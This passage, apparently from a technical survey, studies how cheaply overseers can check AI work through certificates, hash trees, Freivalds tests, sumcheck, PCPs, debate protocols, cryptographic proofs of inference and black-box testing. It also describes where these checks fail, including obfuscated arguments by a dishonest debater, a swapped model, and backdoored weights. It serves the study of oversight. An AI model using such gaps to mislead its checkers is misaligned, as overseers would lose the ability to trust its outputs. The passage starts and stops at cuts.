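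The value of S at point i is the number of overlaps in row i, so the lists are disjoint only if S is zero at all √n of these points. Alice and Bob check that the helper's polynomial is zero there, then test whether it really is S. They pick a random point, Alice sends the values of her √n polynomials at that point, and Bob uses them to compute what S should be. A wrong polynomial would agree with S at fewer than 2√n points.

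For lists of 10¹² bits, arithmetic modulo a prime slightly above 2 × 10¹² keeps the chance of error at about one in a million. The helper sends about two million numbers and Alice sends one million, each of 41 bits, for a total of about 15 megabytes. Sending a full list would take 125 gigabytes, so an untrusted helper can reduce the communication about 8,000-fold. By Klauck's theorem, no certificate could keep it to a few hundred bits as n grows.

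### Checking a stream with too little memory

A certificate can also make up for a lack of memory. Suppose a checker reads an agent's n-bit log once and is later asked about one entry. Without a certificate, the checker needs on the order of n bits of memory to be able to answer about any entry.

Amit Chakrabarti, Graham Cormode and Andrew McGregor introduced a model of such "annotated" streams in 2009. For this problem, if the checker has v bits of memory and the helper then supplies an h-bit certificate, h × v must be at least about n.

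A simple method comes close to the lower bound. The checker divides a log of n = 10¹² bits into a million blocks of a million bits each. It stores a 40-bit polynomial fingerprint of each block, computed at a random point that it keeps secret. The fingerprints take up five megabytes. To answer a question about the log, the helper resends the relevant block (125 kilobytes), and the checker tests it against the stored fingerprint. The certificate length h times the checker's memory v is then about 40 times n. Larger blocks would need less memory but longer certificates.

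The proof of the lower bound resembles Klauck's. The checker runs about h copies of its method in parallel, so that any one false certificate has much less than a 2⁻ʰ chance of being accepted. It can then try all 2ʰ certificates itself, without the helper. This would let it recover any of the n bits from a memory of about h × v bits, which is possible only if h × v is at least about n.

This trade-off assumes a helper with unlimited computing power. If the helper cannot find two inputs with the same hash, a hash tree does far better. The checker hashes the log in blocks of 1,000 bits, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one 256-bit hash remains. The certificate for any block is the block itself and the 30 hashes needed to recompute the final hash, about 8,700 bits in total. Debates and interactive proofs can also reduce how many bits a checker takes in by letting it ask questions.

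For practical oversight, the cryptographic assumption seems worth making. The trade-off would matter again if AI systems became able to break the hash functions in use.

### The energy needed to send a bit

For a long time, many people thought that sending a bit had a minimum energy. The idea came from Shannon's formula for a channel with Gaussian noise, such as a telephone line or a radio link:

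C = W ln(1 + P/(N₀W)).

Here C is the capacity in nats per second, W is the bandwidth, P is the signal power and N₀ is the noise power per unit bandwidth. As W grows without limit, C approaches P/N₀. For thermal noise N₀ is kT, so sending a nat takes at least kT of signal energy, or kT ln 2 per bit.

But the transmission medium need not dissipate the signal power in this formula, as Tasnim, Freitas and Wolpert (2024) point out in *Entropy production in communication channels*. Rolf Landauer made the same objection in 1996 and argued that communication has no universal minimum energy. For example, a particle in a moving trap can carry a bit from one place to another, and the heat from friction falls towards zero as the trap moves more slowly.

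Most real channels do not work like this. Freitas, Harunari and Esposito (2026), in *Thermodynamic efficiency of communication channels*, derive a minimum for a broad class that includes logic gates and the chemical sensors of cells. They make three assumptions:

- The output is the state of a physical system that settles into a distribution determined by the input.
- The sender holds each input for much longer than the output takes to settle.
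- The sender switches from one input to the next instantaneously.

Under these assumptions, the average entropy produced per use of the channel is at least k times I, the mutual information between input and output in nats. When the input switches, the output still has its old distribution and has to relax to the new one. This relaxation produces entropy of at least k times the relative entropy between the two distributions. Averaged over all pairs of successive inputs, this bound is k(I + L), where L, the lautum information, is another measure of dependence and is never negative.

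L is zero only when the output gives no information about the input, so a working channel always produces more than the minimum. The bound does not apply to Landauer's slow protocols because they violate the third assumption.

The excess can be large. Suppose a channel receives 0s and 1s equally often and dissipates only when the input changes. Then k(I + L) has the same formula as the work of Granger and Kantz's measuring device divided by T, again because of an abrupt change. At an error rate of one in a trillion, k(I + L) is 20 times the minimum.

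A noisier channel, with an error rate of one in ten, produces about 1.7 k of entropy per bit conveyed, compared with 13.8 k for the nearly perfect one. Tasnim and colleagues likewise find that, at high capacities, entropy production rises increasingly fast with capacity, so splitting a message across several channels can save energy. But the noise would have to be corrected, and even the small decoder that Abeywardena and Draper studied wastes about 31 kT per data bit, more than the noisier channel saves.

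Freitas and colleagues also show that the most efficient way to use a channel may not be the one that conveys the most information. Repeating a symbol produces less entropy than switching to another. In a nearly error-free channel with two symbols, once a switch produces more than about 6.2 times as much entropy as a repeat, it is most efficient to use one symbol more often than the other.

For the two model files, the energy at 300 K would be:

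| What the site sends | At kT ln 2 per bit | At 10 picojoules per bit |
|---|---|---|
| Whole file (1.6 × 10¹³ bits) | 4.6 × 10⁻⁸ J | 160 J |
| SHA-256 fingerprint (256 bits) | 7.3 × 10⁻¹⁹ J | 2.6 × 10⁻⁹ J |

An optical link inside one of today's data centres uses roughly ten picojoules per bit. That is about 3.5 billion times the ideal minimum, and a long-distance network would use much more. Even so, 160 joules would run a ten-watt lamp for only 16 seconds. Neither figure includes the energy needed to read the files, which a fingerprint does not reduce.

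The result of Freitas and colleagues supplies a positive minimum per bit for many realistic devices, which the argument for a physical limit had lacked. But this minimum is far too small to restrict oversight, and sending fewer bits is easier than approaching it.

### Reaching agreement across many tasks

Whether files match is a question with a definite answer, but humans and AIs face a harder communication problem when they have to agree on how good various outcomes are. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026), mentioned earlier for its bounds on a single task, covers this problem for any number of tasks and participants.

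The model has N agents, some human and some AI, and M tasks. Each task has its own set of D possible states and an objective that gives every state a score from 0 to 1. The agents may start with different beliefs about the true state, and each has some private information. They exchange messages and update their beliefs rationally. They finish when every pair of agents agrees on every task's expected score to within ε, with probability above 1 − δ.

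One more quantity, ν, measures how far apart the agents' initial beliefs are. It is zero if they start with the same beliefs.

Nayebi proves several lower bounds, each for a different class of protocol. They apply to the worst case, meaning that some objectives and beliefs require at least this much communication:

| Protocols covered | Minimum number of bits, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| All protocols | M N² log(1/ε) |
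| Those that leave the agents' beliefs no further apart than a set fraction of ν | M N² (ν + log(1/ε)) |
| Those that first build common beliefs in a particular way, with each bit changing the likelihoods by a limited factor | M N² (Dν + log(1/ε)) |

For one human, one AI, 1,000 tasks and ε = 0.01, the general bound is only about 27,000 bits, or three kilobytes. The bound includes the factor N² because every pair of agents must agree. An overseer may only need each AI to agree with a human, which would involve far fewer pairs.

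Exponential growth comes from M, the number of objectives, or D, the number of possible states. A situation described by 100 yes-or-no features has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, about 10³⁰. If people's values were so irregular that every state needed a separate objective, M would also be about 10³⁰, and no conversation could cover them all. Nayebi therefore concludes that encoding "all human values" is intractable.

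These numbers depend mainly on the assumption that the tasks are separate, so agreeing on one does not help with the others. A single task gives similar numbers if D is 10³⁰ and ν is not tiny, as the bottom row of the table shows. The term that depends on D and ν disappears when the agents start with the same beliefs.

Nayebi also gives a protocol that always reaches agreement within on the order of MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²) messages. Nayebi describes the upper and lower bounds as closely matched up to polynomial terms, but those terms can be very large. For the same 1,000 tasks, with δ also at 0.01, the second term is about 10¹⁹. The true requirement could lie almost anywhere between three kilobytes and that many messages.

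#### Agents with limited computing power

These results assume perfectly rational agents with unlimited computing power. Nayebi also considers agents that can learn about one another's beliefs only by drawing samples. The upper bound on their running time grows exponentially with D. For two agents with common beliefs, one task, and very loose requirements, the bound is a number of steps with more than ten trillion digits. This is only an upper bound for one method, so agents may need far fewer steps.

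Nayebi also proves a lower bound for this kind of method, using two sets of beliefs that differ only by a small amount ν. The agents need on the order of 1/ν samples before they send their first message. If ν is about e^(−D), where D is the number of states, the number of samples is exponential in D and already about 10⁴³ for 100 states.

But beliefs that differ by e^(−D) give almost the same expected score for any objective scored from 0 to 1. Without private information, the agents would already agree to within any ordinary ε. The samples are for finding the tiny difference. An overseer might well want to find it if the rare state is a catastrophe, but that is much stricter than requiring agreement on averages. It also assumes that nobody can point the agents to the dangerous state or search for it directly.

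#### Fewer objectives, or objectives with structure

One objection is that real objectives are not arbitrary lists of scores. If the score in the example with 100 features is a weighted sum of those features, the human can send 100 weights of 14 bits each. These 1,400 bits determine the scores of all 10³⁰ states to within 0.01.

Research on agreement supports this reply. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) studies parties who share information so that someone can choose a good action. Earlier work assumed certain kinds of structure, for example that one party's information is worth less once the other's is known. According to the 2026 paper, the parties need to exchange only a constant number of bits under these assumptions.

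It also shows that the standard agreement protocol, in which the parties exchange beliefs until they agree, can use arbitrarily many bits on some problems that a short exchange can solve. A checker who only has to approve or block an action may therefore need much less than full agreement.

Nayebi largely accepts the reply and recommends choosing a small set of objectives that people can agree on, using protocols that exploit the structure of a task, and concentrating oversight on the states where mistakes would be most dangerous. One candidate for such a set is corrigibility, roughly an AI's willingness to accept correction and shutdown. The lower bounds are therefore better read as a reason not to try to specify everything than as a limit on checking particular things.

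Even when an AI and its overseer agree on objectives, the AI may be able to distinguish situations that look identical to the overseer. Nixon (2026) derives a minimum communication rate for this case in *Semantic Rate-Distortion for Bounded Multi-Agent Communication*. An agent with limited memory can distinguish only a limited number of histories. If the sender distinguishes A classes of histories and the receiver only B, and all classes are equally common, the sender must supply at least log₂(A/B) bits per step. Below that rate, the receiver cannot always recover what the sender intended.

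In one of Nixon's examples, an agent with 16 memory states distinguishes 781 classes and an agent with one memory state distinguishes 289, so the minimum is about 1.4 bits per step. Because the minimum rate grows logarithmically, an AI that distinguished a million times as many situations as its overseer would need to send only about 20 bits per step. The theorem requires the receiver to preserve the sender's full intent, including its beliefs and its choice of action. An overseer who only wants to know whether the next action is safe can ignore distinctions that don't affect the verdict.

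## How little of a computation a checker has to read or redo

A checker can often test an AI's output with far less work than repeating the whole computation. The simplest case is multiplying two matrices (tables of numbers), which makes up most of the arithmetic in a language model.

### Testing a matrix product with random numbers

Suppose a generator takes two n × n matrices, A and B, and returns a matrix C that should be their product. The textbook way to compute AB takes n³ multiplications and almost as many additions. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds published a test that avoids this work:

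1. The checker picks a random vector r, a column of n entries that are each 0 or 1 with equal probability.
2. It multiplies B by r, then multiplies A by the result, which gives A(Br).
3. It multiplies C by r.
4. It accepts C if the two results are equal.

The correct product always passes, because A(Br) equals (AB)r. A wrong product can pass by chance. Chen (2026), in *Deterministic Verification and Computation of Real Matrix Products*, gives an example in which the error AB − C has the rows (1, −1) and (0, 0). C passes if r is (1, 1), because the two errors cancel, but fails if r is (1, 0). Two of the four possible vectors catch the error.

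A wrong C passes at most half the time, for much the same reason that a parity fingerprint misses a difference between two files only half the time. With the rest of r fixed, the discrepancy in a row with a wrong entry changes when the number multiplying that entry switches from 0 to 1, so at most one of the two values can hide the error. As with the fingerprints, each independent repetition halves the chance of a miss, provided that the generator commits to C before r is revealed to it.

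For n = 16,384, the work is:

| Method | Arithmetic operations | Chance of missing an error |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook multiplication | 8.8 × 10¹² | None |
| One Freivalds test | 1.6 × 10⁹ | At most 1/2 |
| Twenty Freivalds tests | 3.2 × 10¹⁰ | Less than one in a million |

One test requires three matrix-vector products, which is about 5,500 times less work than the textbook method (a factor of n/3). Twenty tests take about 270 times less work.

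Drawing the entries of r from a larger set works better than repeating the test. *Maverick* (2026), a paper on outsourcing a language model's arithmetic, draws them from a finite field, so a wrong product passes with probability at most one divided by the size of the field. If the field has about two billion elements, one test is enough for most purposes. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) gives a version that needs only one random number, x, and sets r to (x, x², …, xⁿ). This makes the chance of a miss up to n times higher, or about one in 130,000 here.

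#### A proven gap between multiplying and checking

The factor of n/3 is relative to the textbook method of multiplying, and faster methods exist. In 1969 Volker Strassen found one that takes about n^2.81 operations, and by 2024 others had lowered the exponent to about 2.371. Many researchers expected it to reach 2, which would make multiplying hardly more work than checking.

The exponent of matrix multiplication cannot reach 2. OpenAI proved in October 2026 that it is at most 9/4, and on 24 November that it is also at least 9/4. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) gives a more elementary proof of the upper bound that constructs the algorithms explicitly. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) outlines the proof of the lower bound, which is by contradiction. A faster algorithm could be used to shrink a network that tests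 whether all the words in a list are different, again and again, until the network was smaller than any such network can be. Two independent programs have confirmed the computer-checked proof, according to Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026).

Multiplying therefore takes at least about n^2.25 operations and checking takes about n², so there is a proven gap between them, but it grows slowly. According to Maier, OpenAI's paper also gives a minimum of n^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions for every size. For n = 16,384 that is about 1.5 billion, while one Freivalds test over a large field takes about 0.8 billion operations, so the proven advantage is only about twofold. The rest of the 5,500-fold saving exists because nobody has a practical way to multiply matrices with close to the minimum number of operations.

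Chen proved that a checker that is always right and uses exact arithmetic on real numbers takes at least on the order of n^2.25 steps, so a faster checker in this arithmetic also needs randomness. When a checker that is always right accepts, its arithmetic must have singled out the one correct C. If A and B both change slightly, the correct C changes too, and part of that change is the product of the two small changes. Chen uses this to turn a checker with s steps into a method for approximating a matrix product as closely as desired, with at most 30s multiplications of the kind that count towards the exponent. Whether a similar bound holds for arithmetic modulo a fixed prime is still open.

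#### Checking a model's weights at work

When a language model writes one token at a time, it mostly multiplies fixed weight matrices by vectors that change with each token. *Maverick* points out that Freivalds' test saves no work on a single such product, because multiplying the matrix by a random vector takes as much work as the original product.

The checker can still do less work if it uses the same matrix many times. *Prover efficient public verification of dense or sparse/structured matrix-vector multiplication* (2017) describes a method in which the checker picks a secret random row vector u and computes w = uA once. To check a claimed product y = Ax, it then compares wx with uy. With n = 16,384, each check takes about 33,000 multiplications instead of 268 million. The checker has to keep u secret, because a generator that knew it could easily construct a wrong y that passes.

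### Interactive proofs

Freivalds' test only works for matrix products. Interactive proofs extend the idea to much more general computations by letting the checker ask a prover a series of random questions. The prover is usually the generator or whoever runs it.

The main building block is the sumcheck protocol. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, describe how it reduces a claim about a sum of 2ⁿ terms to n short rounds. Suppose the prover claims that a polynomial g(x₁, …, xₙ) adds up to v over all the ways of setting its variables to 0 or 1. The first round works like this:

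1. The prover leaves x₁ open, adds up g over all settings of the other variables, and sends the resulting polynomial s(X).
2. The checker tests whether s(0) + s(1) = v.
3. The checker picks a random number r from a large finite field and sends it to the prover.
4. Both now replace x₁ with r, and the prover has to defend the claim that the remaining sum equals s(r).

For example, let g = x₁ + 3x₂ + 2x₁x₂. Its four values are 0, 1, 3 and 6, so the true sum is 10 and the correct polynomial is 4X + 3. A prover who claims a sum of 11 cannot send 4X + 3, because it would fail the test in step 2. The prover could send 5X + 3, which passes but agrees with 4X + 3 only at X = 0. If the checker picks r = 6, the prover then has to prove that the remaining sum is 33, when it is actually 27.

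As with the polynomial fingerprints of files, a wrong polynomial is unlikely to match the right one at a random point, so a false claim almost always leads to another false claim. After n rounds, no variables are left to sum over, so the checker evaluates g at a single random point to see whether the last claim is true.

A sum of 2⁴⁰ terms, or about a trillion, takes 40 rounds. If g is quadratic in each variable, the prover sends three numbers per round. In a field whose elements take 124 bits, the checker reads about 15,000 bits in total. The prover has to go through every remaining term in each round, and the number of terms halves each time, so it handles about two trillion in all.

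The final evaluation can still take a lot of work if g depends on a large amount of data, such as a model's weights. In that case the prover commits to the data beforehand with a short fingerprint and later proves that the value at the random point is consistent with the fingerprint. To prove a whole neural network's computation, provers chain sumchecks from the last layer back to the first, turning each claim about a layer's output into a claim about its input.

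### Probabilistically checkable proofs

In a probabilistically checkable proof, or PCP, the prover writes a proof in a very redundant form, and the checker reads a few bits at random positions without exchanging messages with the prover. The redundancy spreads any error across much of the proof, so those bits are likely to reveal it.

A simple version shows how this is possible. Suppose the prover claims to know 300 bits that satisfy a list of conditions. Instead of writing down the 300 bits, the prover writes a table with one entry for every subset of them, recording whether the subset contains an odd or even number of 1s. One round of checking goes as follows:

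1. The checker picks two random subsets, S and T, and reads their entries.
2. It reads a third entry, for the subset of bits that are in S or T but not both.
3. It rejects the table unless the third entry is "odd" exactly when the first two differ.

The checker reads three bits in each round. If at least a tenth of the table would have to change to make it match any string of 300 bits, each round has at least a one-in-ten chance of catching the mismatch. After enough rounds without finding one, the checker can be confident that nearly all of the table is consistent with one string.

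The checker can then test conditions on that string. To find out whether bits 5, 9 and 20 contain an odd number of 1s, it picks a random subset of the bits and reads its entry. It then changes the subset by adding whichever of bits 5, 9 and 20 are missing and removing whichever are present, and reads the entry for the new subset. The two entries differ if the number of 1s is odd. This is safer than reading the entry for {5, 9, 20} directly, which the prover might have falsified. Each of the two entries is at a random position, so the prover cannot falsify them in advance without corrupting much of the table. A second table, covering products of pairs of bits, extends the method to every problem in NP.

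The prover could never write this table, since it would have 2³⁰⁰ entries. The PCP theorem of 1992 shows that every true claim in NP has a PCP of polynomial length, which is feasible in principle to write, and that a checker can test it by reading a constant number of bits. Johan Håstad later showed that three bits per round are enough to keep the chance of accepting a false claim only slightly above one half. Twenty rounds would take 60 bits and reduce that chance to about one in a million.

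The checker still has to read the claim, which here is the list of conditions. The prover has to convert its entire proof into the longer, redundant form, and must not be able to change it once the checker has chosen which positions to read. A hash tree, like the one for an agent's log, prevents such changes. Many current systems for proving AI computations use a similar combination of an error-correcting code and a hash tree.

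### How much of a debate the judge has to read

A second AI with the opposite interest makes a check possible without random tests or cryptography. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed overseeing AI through debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a human judge decides which is right. In *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues worked out how little of such a debate the judge has to read.

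In this model, everyone knows a function f that gives a yes-or-no answer for any n-bit input. Two debaters, Alice and Bob, can both see a particular input x. Alice claims that f(x) = 0, and Bob claims that f(x) = 1. They take turns adding messages to a transcript. The judge then reads individual bits of the input or the transcript, choosing each position based on the bits already read, and names a winner. The rules must ensure that the debater who is right can win whatever the other does.

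The debate query complexity of f is the smallest number of bits that is always enough for the judge to read. The transcript can be any length, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a judge who reads ℓ bits never needs more than about 2^ℓ rounds.

#### The minimum of log n bits

A judge who reads ℓ bits starts at one fixed position. The second position depends on the first bit, so it has at most two possibilities, the third has at most four, and so on. Over all possible debates, the judge therefore reads fewer than 2^ℓ different positions.

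If f depends on every bit of the input, all n input bits must be among those positions. Otherwise, changing a bit outside them could change the right answer without changing what the judge sees. So ℓ must be at least log₂ n, which is 20 bits for an input of a million bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also show that a judge who makes random choices and may be wrong up to a third of the time needs at least log₂ n − 3 bits.

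#### Cross-examination

The protocol that comes close to this minimum treats f as a circuit of logic gates with two inputs each:

1. Alice writes down the output of every gate.
2. Bob points to one gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. If Alice has written 1 as the final output, which contradicts her own claim, he can point to that instead.
3. The judge reads the number of the gate that Bob chose, then three bits of data, namely the gate's output and its two inputs.
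4. If the output is wrong for that type of gate, or if Bob has pointed to a final output of 1, Bob wins. Otherwise Alice wins.

If f is 1 when the number of 1s in the message is odd, three gates can compute it for the earlier message 1011. The first gate compares the first two message bits and outputs 1 if they differ. Each later gate does the same with the previous gate's output and the next message bit. The correct outputs are 1, 0 and 1. Alice, who has to argue for 0, might write 1, 0 and 0. Bob points to the third gate, and the judge reads its inputs, 0 and 1, and its output, 0. The inputs differ, so the output should have been 1, and Bob wins. If Alice had falsified an earlier gate's output instead, Bob would have pointed to that gate.

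The judge reads log₂(size) + 3 bits, where size is the number of gates. In this tiny example that is five bits, more than the message itself. For a circuit of 10¹² gates, identifying a gate takes 40 bits, so the judge reads 43 bits, while Alice's transcript would take up 125 gigabytes. Doubling the size of the circuit would add only one bit to what the judge reads. Erasing those 43 bits would release at least 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules of heat.

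In a shallow circuit, the debaters can also trace a path from the final output down to a single input bit. At each gate, one of them picks the gate input that supports their side. The judge reads one bit per level, plus the input bit at the end. For example, 20 levels of AND gates can test whether a million bits are all 1s, and the judge reads 21 bits, one above the minimum.

It is hard to prove a minimum higher than log₂ n bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that if some function in NP required log₂ n + 6 bits, its circuits would need at least 8n gates, and the best known minimum for such functions was then about 5n gates. Go Check Yourself shows that OpenAI's later work on matrix multiplication implies a stronger result, that circuits for testing whether all the words in a list are different must grow faster than linearly with the list's length. This removes one reason for thinking that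 a higher minimum number of bits is out of reach, but it does not prove that minimum.

#### Which questions a debate can settle

PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains all of NP and probably much more. *AI safety via debate* showed that a polynomial-time judge can settle any PSPACE problem after a debate of polynomial length. Suppose a computation takes 2¹⁰⁰ steps. Alice states what the memory contained halfway through, and Bob says which half contains an error. They repeat this for the disputed half, and after 100 rounds the judge has only one step to check.

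Brown-Cohen and colleagues further reduce the number of bits the judge reads, from a polynomial in n to a multiple of log n. The judge's procedure is itself a circuit of polynomial size, so Alice can write out every step the judge would have taken. Bob points to one he disputes, and the real judge checks only that step.

The reverse also holds. A judge who reads a·log₂ n bits chooses them from at most nᵃ positions, so the debate can be cut to polynomial length, and a polynomial-sized table can list everything the judge might do. A judge who reads on the order of log n bits can therefore decide exactly the functions in PSPACE/poly. The "/poly" means that the computer may use a polynomial amount of advice that depends only on the input's length.

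#### What the debaters and the judge must be able to do

The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Alice has to carry out the whole computation, and Bob has to find the error in it, which may mean repeating it. In the circuit example, they do trillions of operations so that the judge has to read only 43 bits. If a computation takes 2¹⁰⁰ steps, no real debater could run the machine to the halfway point to find its state there.

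Finding the error can be impossible even in a short argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes obfuscated arguments, in which Alice breaks an easy question into many hard subclaims. Bob may know that the conclusion is wrong but not which subclaim is false, so he loses if the rules require him to name one.

The paper's remedy is to let Bob assign a probability to each subclaim. Alice must then pick one of his probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low, so Bob no longer has to find the flaw. This works with debaters of limited power, but only if the argument is stable, which roughly means that small errors in the probabilities do not change the conclusion. According to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), stability is equivalent to a known measure of how sensitive a function is to changes in its inputs.

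The theorem also assumes that the judge rules correctly on the disputed step. This is easy when the step is a logic gate. When the steps are sentences in an argument, the judge may get some wrong, and a dishonest Bob can choose the one most likely to mislead. If the judge would misjudge one step in a million, an argument with a trillion steps contains a million on which Bob could win unfairly. The judge therefore has to be reliable on the hardest step, not just on average.

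*AI safety via debate* treats these results as analogies and does not expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debates between real language models need as few bits as the theorem suggests, and whether the result holds for debaters with limited computing power.

### Proving which model ran

A cryptographic proof of inference lets a customer confirm that a provider has not substituted a smaller model. The provider publishes a commitment to the model's weights and attaches to each answer a proof that the committed model produced it from the given prompt. A zero-knowledge proof does this without revealing the weights.

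Most of these proofs use sumcheck for the matrix products and lookup arguments for the remaining functions. In a lookup argument, the prover publishes a table of all valid input-output pairs and proves that every pair used in the computation appears in it.

The proof must refer to an exact function, which ordinary inference does not provide. Floating-point rounding depends on the chip's software and on which requests run together, and one changed token can change all the later ones. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) therefore replaces the model with a version that uses only integers, even to choose each token from a fixed random seed.

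Even integer arithmetic can go wrong, because the proof works modulo a prime. Sable uses a prime of about 2³¹, and a single entry of a matrix product can reach 2²⁹. If a sum passed the prime and wrapped around, a dishonest prover could change the computation and still satisfy the equations. Solberg's system therefore proves that every intermediate value stays within set limits.

Proving was slow until recently. zkLLM, a 2024 system, took about 13 minutes to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model had processed 2,048 tokens. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, proving took 388 seconds, the proof was 183 kilobytes, and checking took 2.4 seconds.

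Newer systems include DeepProve, which ran on ordinary processors, and FlashProve, from Anthropic. Attestable's figures come from the company's blog. Xia and colleagues and Solberg give these numbers:

| System | Model | Tokens per second | Proof size | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | 2.6 | Under 200 kB | Not given |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3, 270 million | 1.4 | Not given | 1 to 3.7 s |
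| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion | 53 | 4.4 to 7.9 MiB | Not given |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 44 | 135 MiB | 19 s |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion | 111 | 18.8 MB | Not given |

The speeds are not directly comparable, because the systems ran on different hardware and prove different things. FlashProve processes a window of 1,024 tokens, but under its default policy the proof checks only the next token. Llama 4 Maverick also uses only about 16 billion of its parameters for any one token. A Sable proof covers every token of the reply, including the random choices. However, it is not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a secret model's weights, whereas FlashProve keeps the weights secret.

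#### Who pays for the proof

Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove an answer as to compute it. For 4,096 tokens, the work divides roughly like this:

| Method | Generator's side | Checker's side |
|---|---|---|
| The checker reruns the model | 2 seconds on a GPU | 2 seconds on a GPU, with a copy of the weights |
| The generator supplies a proof | 95 seconds on a GPU | 19 seconds on one CPU core |

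A single CPU core running 100 billion operations a second would need about 45 minutes to rerun the model, so the proof cuts the checker's work more than a hundredfold. But the total work, including the original run, rises from about 4 seconds of GPU time to about 95. Solberg puts the price of a proof for this many tokens at 6.4 cents.

If the arithmetic is exactly reproducible, a checker that has the weights and a GPU is better off rerunning the model than using a proof. A proof makes more sense when the weights are secret or when many people want to check the same answer. They can all check the same proof, so it takes less total GPU time than separate reruns once there are about 45 checkers.

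Xia and colleagues attribute the extra work mainly to how much the prover has to handle. It must account for every intermediate value, encode and commit to the data, and use arithmetic that AI chips were not built for. For one sequence of 16,384 tokens, Sable commits to about 600 billion numbers and performs 700 billion lookups.

Splitting the proving work across machines shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total work. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer separately and in parallel, so with enough machines the delay is the time to run the model once plus the time to prove the slowest layer.

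The provider can also prove only part of the computation. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), the provider commits to the values in every layer and then proves a random sample of layers. If the provider swapped in a different model, every layer would be wrong and any sample would expose it. If it tampered with one layer out of 80, a sample of eight would miss the tampering nine times in ten. The protocol in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* reveals only the values along a path through the network. Committing to the whole computation takes about 6 milliseconds and checking takes about 12 milliseconds, but the proof is about 3.4 megabytes and most of the computation goes unchecked.

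All of these proofs also rest on cryptographic assumptions, some of which AI may weaken. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson predicts that some of the algorithms AI is now finding will break cryptosystems in current use (*HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, 2026). Sable relies on hash functions and zkLLM on elliptic curves, so a new attack might affect only one of them.

### Where the savings stop

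Each of these methods works only for claims with an exact meaning, such as AB = C or "this circuit outputs 1". Nobody has a circuit for "this advice is sound" or "this report is not misleading", so a debater has no gates to dispute. A judge can still hear a debate about such a claim, but the guarantee of log₂(size) + 3 bits does not apply.

Writing an exact specification can also change which model the proof covers. Sable's integer version of Qwen2.5 picks the same most likely token as the original at only 86% of positions. The proof is exact, but it covers this slightly different model, so anyone relying on it needs to know how well the integer version performs.

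Some precise claims have no known short certificate. One satisfying assignment proves that a list of conditions on 300 variables can be satisfied, but to prove that no assignment works, a prover may have to rule out all 2³⁰⁰. Sumcheck can verify that no assignment works in 300 short rounds, because the number of satisfying assignments is a sum over all settings of the variables. The checker does little work, but with known methods the prover would have to add up 2³⁰⁰ terms in the worst case.

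A better method might exist. If P equalled NP, the checker could settle such questions quickly without a certificate. Aaronson wrote in late November 2026 that a proof of P ≠ NP felt close, but even such a proof would not rule out short certificates for claims of this kind.

Claims about an AI's behaviour often cover every possible prompt. For example, "This model never reveals the password" is false if even one prompt makes the model reveal it, and with the standard vocabulary there are 2¹⁷⁰⁰⁰ prompts of 1,000 tokens.

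A proof that a model ran does not show that its answer is right. If Qwen2.5 gives the wrong date for a treaty, Sable can prove that it gave that date. The proof rules out a swapped model, a shortened reply or a rigged random choice, but the committed weights may contain mistakes or a hidden backdoor. For a mathematical answer, the generator could also supply a computer-checked proof of the answer. For most other answers, the checker has to judge the content directly or test the model to find out how often it is wrong.

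## How many trials it takes to rule out rare failures

A checker can estimate how often a model fails by running it many times and counting the failures. Engineers call this black-box testing because the tester looks only at inputs and outputs. It finds common failures quickly, but ruling out rare ones takes very many trials.

### The black-box bound

Suppose a system fails with probability ε on each use, independently of other uses. It gets through n trials without failing with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. When it does, its results look exactly like those of a perfect system, so any tester who would accept the perfect system must also accept this one with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.

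To keep that probability below δ, the tester needs

n ≥ ln(1/δ) / (−ln(1 − ε)) ≈ ln(1/δ)/ε.

The approximation works because −ln(1 − ε) is almost equal to ε when ε is small. For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(1/δ) is about 3, so the tester needs about 3/ε clean trials.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials at 95% confidence | Energy to run them | Landauer bound for one bit per trial |
|---|---|---|---|
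| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 0.93 kilowatt-hours | 9 × 10⁻¹⁸ J |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 0.93 megawatt-hours | 9 × 10⁻¹⁵ J |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 0.93 gigawatt-hours | 9 × 10⁻¹² J |

The third column assumes 0.31 watt-hours per trial. A one-gigawatt power station would take almost an hour to supply the energy in the bottom row. The last column gives the minimum heat from erasing a random pass-or-fail bit after each trial, which is smaller than the energy in the third column by a factor of about 4 × 10²³. The tester could generate even less heat, since a single bit can record whether any trial has failed so far.

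The number of trials needed grows slowly as the required confidence rises. Going from 95% to 99.9999% confidence raises it from 3/ε to 13.8/ε, while ruling out a failure rate ten times lower takes ten times as many trials. A tester who allows one failure needs about 4.7/ε trials for 95% confidence.

The bound does not depend on output length, so a system could write much more per use without needing more trials. But the tolerable failure rate usually falls as use grows. At a billion uses a day, a model that fails once in a million uses fails about 1,000 times a day. If a developer wants 95% confidence that a deployment of N uses will have no more than one failure on average, ε is 1/N and the test takes 3N trials.

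### Lessons from aircraft software

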